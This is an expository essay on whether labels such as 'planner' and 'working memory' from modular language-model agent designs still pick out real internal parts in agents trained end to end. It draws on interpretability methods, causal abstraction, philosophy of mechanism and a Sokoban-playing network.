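# Do labels such as "planner" and "working memory" still describe agents trained end to end?

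## How agents built from named parts became single trained models

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a language model works on a task over many steps. The model writes text, some of which triggers a tool such as a web search, and the tool's result is added to the model's input before it writes again. Everything in the agent other than the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) is called the harness. It consists of the prompts, the tools, the program that runs the loop, the stored files and the permissions. Early designers built much of the harness from separate pieces of software, which they gave names like planner, memory and tool-user. By 2025 several laboratories were training one model to do all of these jobs, but people kept using the names. Experiments can help answer whether the names still refer to anything inside such a model or only describe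 how it behaves.

### The blueprint of 2023

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gave an unusually systematic account of agents built from named parts. Its framework, CoALA, takes its parts from cognitive architectures, programs in which earlier AI researchers made perception, memory and planning explicit components. In Soar, the best-known of these, a long-term store holds hand-written rules, and a rule fires when its conditions match the contents of a working memory. CoALA replaces these rules with a language model.

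A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so a CoALA agent needs memory that persists between calls. Working memory is a data structure in the harness that holds what matters for the current decision, including recent observations, active goals, and intermediate results. Before each call, the harness fills in a prompt from working memory, and after the call it parses the model's output and writes the results back. The model's own context, the text it can currently read, is therefore only a selection from CoALA's working memory. Long-term memory is divided into episodic memory, which stores past experience, semantic memory, which stores facts, and procedural memory, which stores know-how. For a shop assistant, one of the paper's examples, episodic memory would hold a customer's earlier purchases, semantic memory would hold the list of items for sale, and procedural memory would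 include the functions that query both.

CoALA divides actions into external and internal ones. External actions affect the world outside the agent, such as moving a robot, talking to a person or loading a website. Internal actions operate only on the agent's memories: retrieval copies from long-term into working memory, reasoning uses the model to update working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. In each decision cycle, the agent proposes one or more candidate actions, evaluates them, selects one, executes it, takes in the result and starts over. Not all agents include the three steps before execution. ReAct, a widely copied design that alternates a written thought with a tool call, only proposes. SayCan, a kitchen robot, only evaluates, scoring a fixed list of 551 skills. Tree of Thoughts, a puzzle-solving method, proposes, evaluates and selects.

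Nearly all the connections between components in this blueprint run through the harness. The language model's weights, however much they contain, are classed together as the implicit half of procedural memory, and the agent's code is the explicit half. Sumers and colleagues advise that agents "should be structured and modular". Their reasons come from software engineering, where shared terms make agents comparable and standard components are easier to test and reuse. This is good advice for building agents, but it doesn't cover how a trained network organises itself.

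### One question, two agents

*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent with three modules, called Planner, Worker and Solver. One test question, paired with the text of the 2023 State of the Union address, was "Is Speaker of the House this year older than last year?" The Planner, a language model given a prompt and some worked examples, writes the entire plan before receiving any search results. For this question, the plan might be to find the current Speaker in the address and store the name in slot 1, search the web for last year's Speaker and store that name in slot 2, then look up both ages. The Worker carries out each tool call and fills the slots, so "age of slot 1" becomes a usable query once slot 1 contains a name. The Solver, also a language model, then uses the question, plan and evidence to write the answer.

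Here "planner" names a part of the program that a programmer can open and change. Xu and colleagues replaced the Planner with a much smaller model trained on about 2,000 plans that had led to correct answers. They had separated planning mainly for efficiency, not to imitate cognition. A ReAct-style agent rereads its whole history at every step, and planning in advance avoids this. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, their agent used about 2,000 tokens (word pieces) per question with 42.4% accuracy, while ReAct used 9,800 with 40.8% accuracy.

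Even so, the modules' jobs were not fully separate. In the main experiments, GPT-3.5 served as both Planner and Solver, with different prompts. Xu and colleagues also found that results improved when the prompt told the Solver to use the plans and evidence "with caution". They attributed this to the Solver's own reasoning making up for mistakes by the other two modules, which means that a module meant to summarise was also doing some of the problem-solving.

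The same question could also go to a model trained with the method in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). A short prompt tells the model to reason whenever it gets new information, search as often as needed and then answer. The model might write that it needs two names, then write a query between two markers. A small program detects the closing marker, pauses the model, sends the query to a search engine, pastes the top results into the text and restarts the model. The model might then write a second query, a correction to the first, or the answer. The same weights produce the plan, the queries and the digest of the results in one growing text, with no separate module for planning.

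Jin and colleagues restricted their instructions to this format to avoid favouring any particular way of solving problems, and trained the model only on whether its final answers were right. Across seven question-answering datasets, the trained 7-billion-parameter model beat systems that add retrieval to a language model by an average of 41% in relative terms, and the 3-billion-parameter model beat them by 20%. *ReSearch* (2025) used a similar method, also without giving the model examples of reasoning steps to imitate. Commercial products also moved towards end-to-end training. Google's first "Deep Research" agent ran on an engineered pipeline, whereas OpenAI trained a model, based on its o3, to work out the research strategy itself.

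Search-R1 retains two parts of the old design. The first is a thin harness, a program that limits the number of actions and inserts a stock prompt to rethink when the model's output fits no valid format. The second is the labels, which remain as markers around stretches of reasoning, search and answer. These markers sort the text by kind, but they would look the same whether one mechanism or several produced the text between them.

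### Two definitions

Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, put the change into two definitions. Both use the symbol π_θ for the language model's policy, meaning the rule that maps what the model has seen to probabilities for what it does next; θ stands for the weights. In a pipeline agent, the action a comes out of a hand-made function around that policy:

a = f_pipeline(π_θ)

The function can be a program that calls the model several times, as in ReWOO, or just a prompt that steers the model into a set pattern. In a model-native agent the wrapper drops out, and the agent's policy is the model's policy:

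π_agent ≡ π_θ

Sang and colleagues call this policy "monolithic", which fairly describes where the boundary between model and harness lies but doesn't show that the planner and the memory have disappeared from the weights. A policy is a mapping from inputs to outputs, or to probabilities of outputs. The second equation equates two such mappings, and networks with very different insides can compute the same one. Suppose an engineer packed the weights of ReWOO's Planner and Solver into one big network, with a switch inside that routes the work to one or the other. The equation would be true of that network, which would contain a planner that one could cut out. It would also be true of a network whose planning was spread across every weight.

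The vocabulary is unsettled for the same reason. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) surveys much the same agents and still describes planning, tool use and memory as "interdependent policies that can be jointly optimized", but its formal model has only one policy. Both descriptions fit the mathematics, which suggests that the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either.

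Sumers and colleagues anticipated this in a thought experiment about a future GPT that simulates all of CoALA's mechanisms "implicitly in neurons". They thought such a model was unlikely in the near term, but suggested that if one were built, CoALA could guide the search for its circuits. CoALA is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but it would help find the circuits only if they divide along CoALA's lines, and nothing in the framework guarantees that they do.

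### What a reward for the outcome leaves open

Perhaps the training method settles the matter where the definition does not. Reinforcement learning works by trial and score. In the version that Zhang and colleagues set out for agents, the world is in some state s_t at step t, the agent sees only part of it, and the policy produces an action a_t, which is either ordinary text or a structured command such as a search. The world then moves to a new state, with some randomness. Training looks for the weights that make the expected total reward over a whole attempt, τ, as large as possible:

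J(θ) = E_{τ∼π_θ} [ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

Here R is the reward at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula allows rewards for intermediate steps. End-to-end reinforcement learning on outcomes trains the whole policy only on a score for the finished attempt, which Sang and colleagues write as R(τ). In Search-R1, the score is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

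That score specifies little, as a small calculation shows. Group relative policy optimization, one of the algorithms Jin and colleagues used, samples several attempts at the same question and compares them. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the question about the Speakers and gets one right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so the right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens the model wrote in the right attempt more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, within limits that keep any one update small. The update leaves out text from the search engine.

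Every token the model wrote in the correct attempt gets the same +1.7, including the sentence that laid out a plan, the query, and any pointless extra search. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a practical problem of credit assignment, because it is hard to tell which tool call helped when the only score comes at the end of a long attempt.

An outcome reward does not depend on how the network arrived at its tokens, so two networks that answer equally well earn the same reward even if only one has a distinct planning circuit. The reward therefore neither requires nor rules out an internal division of labour. Specialised circuits might develop because they are an easy way to score well, or they might already exist when this training begins. As Sang and colleagues stress, the training refines a model that has learned from huge amounts of text and does not start from random weights.

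### Looking inside the network

The remaining option is to inspect the model. The language models in these agents are typically transformers, which share a basic layout. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which reads from the vector and adds to it. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and blocks of simple units called neurons (MLPs) process the information at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

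Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a toy example of how these pieces work together to continue "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Real circuits are much messier. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, concluded that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural components, because single neurons and heads often respond to several kinds of thing and some representations seem to span multiple layers. Researchers therefore have to test for a planner rather than expect to find it in the architecture diagram, and three methods recur.

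A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher feeds a model several hundred sentences about landmarks, records the activations at one layer, labels each sentence with the landmark's country, and trains a probe to predict the label. If the probe also works on landmarks that weren't in its training data, the country can be read from that layer, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses. A probe also finds only what the researcher thought to label, and with so many activations to choose from, it can rely on a spurious correlation.

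Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations by changing them and observing the effect on its answer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite some activations, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched activations carry information about the landmark that the model uses to answer. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where that information matters. The method reveals only components that treat the two prompts differently, so the choice of prompts determines what it finds. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, for example, would trace the language of the text instead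 of the landmark.

Copying activations from a working run into a broken one shows which are *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way shows which are *necessary*. In the Nobel example, breaking either the head or the late neuron destroys the answer, but restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back and restoring the head alone does not. This is because the neuron's restored activation already includes the head's contribution. Similarly, a patch that swaps one plan for another shows that the plan passes through that spot, but the planning may have happened earlier.

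Ablation, the bluntest method, disables a component by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs, to see what the model can no longer do. For example, if a text says that John and Mary went to a shop together and then breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", a competent model continues with "Mary". Certain attention heads bring the name forward, so disabling one should spoil the answer. The damage is often smaller than expected because a normally idle backup head takes over, which can make an important component look dispensable. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the same self-repair as a complication for activation patching, along with the labour of designing suitable prompts.

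Ablation can also make a component look more specialized than it is. The activations in the Colosseum run encode the landmark, but they also encode that the text is in English and is about a location, and zeroing them may destroy any of this information. The model could then fail because it has lost something as general as the ability to read the prompt. To show that a component does one particular job, a researcher also has to show that other jobs survive its removal. Ideally, damage to a different component would disrupt those other jobs and spare the first, a pattern neuropsychologists call a double dissociation.

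## What would make a label the name of a real part

Suppose an agent trained like Search-R1 gets the question about the two Speakers. It looks up the current Speaker, then the previous one, then both ages, and answers correctly. Most people would say it planned its searches. Some would add that the model contains a planner, which could mean any of three things. The network might have a component that plans and does little else. It might have an internal quantity that represents the plan and guides the searches but is spread across several components. Or "planner" might only be a convenient way to describe searches made in a sensible order.

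### Separable parts, causal variables or useful description

By the most demanding standard, a label names a separable part that a researcher can locate, change and remove. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, expect trained networks to have such parts. In their view, components take on specialised roles during training that programmers don't usually anticipate, and researchers should look for them the way biologists look for the working parts of an organism. The parts need not be neurons or layers, and some may be circuits spread across the network. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this problem. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text,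 which explained the mistake and made others like it easy to predict. If an agent's planner were a real part, understanding it could similarly help researchers predict how the agent will behave in situations nobody has tested.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set a weaker requirement, that something in the network behaves like a variable in a proposed algorithm when a researcher alters it. For example, the variable might be whether two numbers, x₁ and x₂, are equal. Suppose one unit outputs x₁ − x₂ when that is positive and zero otherwise, and a second unit does the same for x₂ − x₁. If the numbers are equal, both units output zero, and if they differ, exactly one output is positive. The pair therefore carries the variable, but neither unit does so alone, because the first also outputs zero when x₂ is larger, and the second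 when x₁ is larger.

Trained networks are usually messier than this. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Researchers could not find any set of units that corresponded to "this pair matches", but they found the variable after rotating the coordinates they used to describe a layer's activations. If "planner" names a causal variable of this kind, the planner can be real even if every neuron involved also has other functions.

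The third answer is that the labels only describe behaviour, and a stronger form of it holds that patterns in behaviour can themselves be real. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) shows six frames of 900 dots each. The same program produced all six by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones and adding different amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" takes far fewer, as long as the exceptions are few. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot one. He thought that beliefs are real in this way, because attributing them to people lets us predict what they will do. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that physicists find useful. His "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around every sock he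 had ever lost, is equally well defined but useless.

Dennett placed this "mild realism" between the views of Jerry Fodor, who held that a pattern of beliefs must ultimately be a pattern of structures in the brain, and Paul Churchland, who denied that beliefs exist. One could take any of these three positions on an agent's planner.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, defend something close to the descriptive answer for symbols such as those of logic and grammar. They argue that symbolic systems characterise the abstract problems that minds and networks solve (what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level), while the network solves them through non-symbolic processes. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, likewise prefers to describe AI learning by its function, because such descriptions don't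 depend on implementation details. Neither work is about agents. Applied to agents, the view would be that CoALA's vocabulary describes the agent's job and leaves open whether its machinery has matching parts. Griffiths and colleagues also treat the inside of the network as an open question, and guess that networks fall somewhere between implementing traditional symbolic systems and being nothing like them.

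### From a function to a place

In his 1975 paper *Functional Analysis*, the philosopher Robert Cummins gave the standard account of how people arrive at labels like these. They explain a system's capacity by breaking it into simpler capacities that produce it when exercised in the right order. The function of each item is its contribution to the whole. For example, the agent's ability to answer the question about the Speakers breaks down into working out which facts it needs, fetching them, holding on to them and comparing them. Cummins allowed the simpler capacities to belong either to components or to the system as a whole. A cook baking a cake, for instance, uses the same two hands to measure, mix and heat the ingredients. A correct functional analysis of an agent therefore doesn't establish that it has a component for each function.

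William Bechtel and Robert Richardson distinguished decomposition from localisation in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). Kästner and Crook, who draw on them, define decomposition as breaking a phenomenon into sub-functions, and localisation as assigning a sub-function to the part thought to implement it. Decomposition can succeed even when localisation fails. Localisation was trivial for the agents of 2023 because programmers had written a separate module for each function. Researchers have to localise functions in a model trained end to end by experiment, and they may not succeed.

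In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) explained why localisation is more likely to succeed in some systems than in others. He identified subsystems by how strongly their parts interact. In a chart of who talks to whom in a society, for example, the dense clusters are its groups, wherever their members live. Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If temperatures start out very different from cubicle to cubicle, each room evens out within hours, while the whole building takes days. One can therefore study a room on its own for a few hours, and over the longer run the rest of the building affects it only through average temperatures.

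A part can be separable without being isolated. A planner in a network would have to receive the question and pass on its plan, and it could also slightly affect other computations. But "planner" would no longer name a part if nobody could follow the planning without tracing nearly everything else in the network.

Simon also argued that we should expect complex systems to have parts. In his parable, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 pieces, and the phone keeps interrupting them. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces each, so he loses little work at each interruption. Tempus builds without subassemblies, so his unfinished watch falls apart every time. Simon estimated that, with a one per cent chance of interruption at each piece, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. By the same reasoning, evolution should reach complex organisms much faster through stable intermediate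 forms. It isn't clear that this carries over to neural networks, because training adjusts a great many weights at once and a half-trained network doesn't fall apart when the run stops. So although the parable is a good reason to expect animals to have organs, it is only a weak reason to expect a policy to contain a planner.

Carl Craver's mutual manipulability test, from *Explaining the Brain* (2007), addresses which components belong to a mechanism. Changing the component should change the activity, and changing the activity should change the component. Damage to the hippocampus disrupts memory, and giving someone a route to memorise changes what the hippocampus does. A computer's power supply passes only the first half of the test. Cutting the power stops all planning, but the power supply does the same thing whichever plan the computer is making. Critics have objected that nobody can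 change a whole activity without also changing some of its parts, so the second half isn't an independent causal experiment. Checking both directions still helps distinguish a planner from a component that planning merely depends on, such as the power supply.

### Five tests, in order of difficulty

These ideas suggest five tests. The table applies them to the agent with the question about the Speakers.

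| Test | What would count as passing |
|---|---|
| Fit | "It plans its searches" predicts the agent's behaviour better than a simpler description does. |
| Decoding | A probe can read the next lookup from the activations before the agent writes the query. |
| Alteration | Overwriting that information with a different lookup makes the agent write the different query. |
| Selective removal | Disabling the component ruins the order of the searches but spares grammar, tool format and reading. Damage elsewhere does the reverse. |
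| Reuse | The same component carries the plan when the agent books a trip or repairs a program. |

If a label fits an agent's behavior but passes no other test, the evidence supports using it only as a description. If altering the internal state that the label refers to changes behavior as the label predicts, the evidence supports calling that state a causal variable. To count as a separable part, it must also be possible to remove it without disrupting the agent's other functions. Reuse of the same part across tasks shows that the label is general enough.

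How well a label fits a network's behaviour is weak evidence of what is inside it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. All of them had learned to track, with 100% accuracy, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. For each network, the study looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried this information, meaning that swapping in those units' activations from another input changed the output accordingly more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A poor fit doesn't prove that there is no planner either, because a network could have a planning mechanism whose effects on behaviour get lost among other influences. Similarly, the noisiest of Dennett's frames looks completely random, although the same program printed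 it and the others.

**Decoding.** Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something: the state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to be wrong about the thing. A probe tests only the first. The third is easy to overlook, but it can provide good evidence. Suppose the agent skips the second search, and its activations look as they normally do when it already has the second name. The mistaken internal state would then explain the skipped search, which gives some reason to think the state really stands for "name already found".

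**Alteration.** Altering the part must change behaviour in the particular way the label predicts. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the activations of twelve selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also held for rephrased questions and new ones. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with values from other capital questions barely changed the answers, because these neurons took nearly the same values whatever the question was. They provided something the model needed, but it had nothing to do with which city was correct, so it would be wrong to label them as knowledge about capitals.

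A second experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of twelve neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the run on the harder one. Qwen3-1.7B then began its answer with the intermediate name in 9 of 11 such chains, and patching random neurons never had this effect. This is much better evidence because the new answer was the one expected from the copied content. However, activations from an unrelated chain also weakened the right answer considerably, so some of the effect was disruption.

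**Selective removal.** If damage to a component ruins planning but spares grammar, the component may be a planner, or planning may be harder than grammar and suffer first from any damage. A double dissociation, in which damage to a second component has the opposite effect, deals with this problem because planning can't be both harder and easier than grammar. In a classic example from memory research, the patient H.M. could repeat back a short string of digits but formed almost no lasting memories of new events. Another patient, K.F., could hold only a digit or two in mind but had fairly normal long-term learning. The two cases suggest that short-term and long-term memory rely on at least partly different mechanisms. In 2026, researchers applied the same logic to neurons in language models.

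A double dissociation can appear even when two abilities share components. If planning depends mostly on component A and a little on B, and grammar mostly on B and a little on A, damaging A will mainly impair planning and damaging B will mainly impair grammar, roughly as if each ability had its own module. Simon's nearly decomposable systems should show this pattern, so the useful result is how much planning the damage destroys and how much of everything else survives.

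A component that carries plans only in questions about politicians is a poor candidate for "the planner". In a related test, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured whether a task's circuit stays the same across inputs and whether it differs from the circuits of unrelated tasks. Circuits made of large components were consistent across inputs but not specific to the task, because they consisted largely of the same MLP blocks for every task. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to the task but varied from input to input. A planner would have to lie somewhere between these, in a part of the network that is used across many kinds of planning and is not used when there is nothing to plan.

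### One tiny network, 45,543 readings

All of these tests seem to assume that there is a fact about how the network divides into parts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, challenge that assumption with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, and had learned XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

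There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One method checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and returns 1 if at least one is but not both. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and returns 1 in either case. Only the first of these methods needs a detector for "both inputs are 1". Asking whether a network that computes XOR contains that detector is a small version of asking whether an agent contains a planner.

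Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of units and connections that lead from the inputs to the output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. Then they tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. On average, a circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543.

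One unit can have several correct interpretations. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so that its outputs over the four possible cases are 0, 1, 1 and 2. A researcher who draws the line between 0 and 1 will conclude that the unit detects "at least one", while one who draws it between 1 and 2 will conclude that it detects "both". Both interpretations are consistent with everything the unit does.

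Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of units that matched their intermediate steps. A match required that swapping activations between inputs always have the effect expected from the algorithm, which is a very strict form of the alteration test. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

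As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks with the same weights, but it is far from evidence that their decompositions are unique.

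The evidence from language models is mixed so far. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons in the experiment on chains of facts. In Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough to change Scar to Simba. In some of the chains that all twelve neurons could flip, two subsets with no neurons in common could each make the model prefer the intermediate name. This was true of 3 of 10 such chains for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. These alternatives were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, but Yavuz chose the cut-off for this comparison after seeing some of the data.

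Some of this multiplicity is harmless. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews earlier findings, including one that several interchangeable circuits in Llama-2 7B write the answer in parallel during step-by-step reasoning. A label can still name a real part when several circuits do the same job, although this redundancy complicates selective removal, as backup heads do. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes a more troubling kind. It varied seven defensible choices that an analyst has to make, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. When that happens, two careful researchers could report different planners in the same model.

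### Fitting any algorithm to any network

The variables that Geiger and colleagues look for face a more general objection. Their theory of causal abstraction has an exact definition of what it takes for an algorithm H to describe a network L:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is a change that a researcher makes inside the network, ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm, and the function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The equation holds if changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same outcome as making the matching change to the algorithm and running that. If it holds for every change under consideration, the algorithm correctly predicts what each one does to the network.

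The translation is the weak point. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, every layer preserves all information about the input, every output is reachable from every layer, and the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. They consider these assumptions realistic.

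This works roughly because, if no layer loses information, each internal state identifies the input that produced it. A sufficiently powerful translation can recover the input from the state, compute the algorithm's variable on its own, and then find an internal state from which the remaining layers produce the required output. The translation therefore performs the computation that the researcher meant to attribute to the network.

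Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice too. One of their tasks was to name the person who receives something, as in the sentence about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. The proposed algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the text named the giver first or second. They trained translations for Pythia language models and counted how often a swap had the effect the algorithm predicted. With a flexible translation, this rate reached 100% even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. So an unrestricted search of this kind would find a planner in an untrained network.

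### Limiting the translation

The most common remedy is to allow only simple translations. Interpretability researchers mostly use linear ones, such as the rotation that revealed the "this pair matches" variable, because they assume that networks store information along directions in their activation space. Experiments by Sutter and colleagues give this restriction some support. In the largest Pythia model they tested, a flexible translation scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear translations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly as the model learned the task, as it should if the method detects something the model has learned.

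Still, nobody has shown that the assumption is true in general. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences in a form no linear map can separate, although in 2025 they knew of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear translations but admit that they cannot formally justify this. They also found that a linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so it too may be learning the task to some extent.

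Geiger and colleagues respond differently. They are inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm that fits under some translation, however contrived, but they argue that some of these algorithms explain nothing. They say a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs and after further training. They cite work in which locating variables with linear maps helped predict how models would handle changed versions of a task. In one example, the task was to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and the changed version gave the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The contrived translations do badly by this standard. Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on one set of names, and it failed when they tested it on another set.

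This seems to be the better of the two remedies, because it doesn't depend on a guess about how networks store information. It also makes reuse essential, because a plan variable found on one set of questions might be an artefact of a powerful search. The way to rule this out is to try the same translation, unchanged, on questions of another kind.

### More than one correct level

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises the assumption that a network has a single correct division into parts, which it calls the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without supposing that only one of these is the correct way to divide up living things. A simple component at one level, such as a neuron that fires, is a whole mechanism at the level below. The paper would judge a decomposition of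 a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and it expects different purposes to favour different decompositions. Someone who wants to stop an agent from making a dangerous plan may need a different decomposition from someone who wants to know how planning will generalise.

This resolves much apparent disagreement. "The model has a plan variable" and "these forty neurons compute the next query" can both be true. It also means that anyone who claims to have found a planner should specify the level and the purpose.

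The conflicting explanations of the XOR network are harder to reconcile in this way. An account of a cell and an account of an organism are compatible because they describe different things. Méloux and colleagues kept both the purpose and the method of simplification fixed, and still found explanations that contradict each other. They suggest two responses. One is to accept any explanation that predicts and controls the network well enough. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The other response is to tighten the criteria, for instance by requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. Preferring the simplest circuit is not enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

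For XOR, the pragmatic response is reasonable because there are only four possible inputs and every interpretation gets them right. Agents often meet new situations, so rival accounts of the same agent are much more likely to predict different behaviour. Two proposed circuits might explain an agent's searches equally well on a set of benchmark questions but differ on whether the agent will revise its plan or continue to the next lookup when a search returns nothing. A researcher can make a search fail and see which account is right.

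## A planner found inside a Sokoban-playing network

The best candidate so far for a learned planner is in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The network learned by reinforcement alone, and researchers now understand much of how it chooses its moves. However, it has only about 1.3 million weights and isn't a language model.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a single bad push, such as one into a corner, can make the level unsolvable. The levels in this research have four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The agent earns points for each box on a target and a larger bonus for finishing, and it loses a small amount for every step.

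Programs that plan usually combine a model of the world, which predicts what each action would do, with a search procedure that tries out sequences of actions in the model. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network could learn to plan with neither of these built in. Their network, DRC (for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), keeps its internal state as a stack of maps. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers there with those of the eight surrounding squares, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is a "tick". If i_t is the encoded board at step t and f is one tick, the state s changes like this:

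s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

The state carries over from one move to the next, so the network can continue a computation it began earlier. Nothing in this design represents the rules of Sokoban, a sequence of moves or a search.

After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of the test levels. Three networks with structures designed for planning solved between 56% and 84%, and a recurrent network without the board layout solved 74%. DRC also solved more levels when Guez and colleagues made it stand still for a few steps before its first move, which gave it extra ticks to compute. They counted this as a sign of planning, along with its ability to handle new levels and to learn from limited data. But this evidence is all behavioural, and a large enough collection of learned rules of thumb might behave the same way.

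### The plan as a map of arrows

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC network that solved 97.3% of new levels. They set three conditions for saying that an agent plans. It must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions. It must evaluate those plans by predicting their consequences, using any method. The plans must also influence what it does.

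To look for a plan, the researchers first had to guess how the network would represent it. What happens to a square in Sokoban depends mostly on its neighbours, so they guessed that the network would attach its plan to individual squares. They defined two concepts for each square. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square again before the level ends, and if so, from which direction. The second is whether the agent will push a box off the square, and if so, in which direction. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values are known only once the level is over, so a probe that reads them early on is predicting what the agent will do.

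The probes were tiny. Each took the 32 numbers at one square in one layer, g, and computed a score for each value k by multiplying them by 32 weights and adding up the results:

score_k = w_k · g

Each probe has only 160 weights, 32 for each of five values, so it has little room to work out a route on its own. Bush and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the squares in a class and rarely puts other squares in it. For box pushes, the probes on the middle layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. Probes that read the raw board scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

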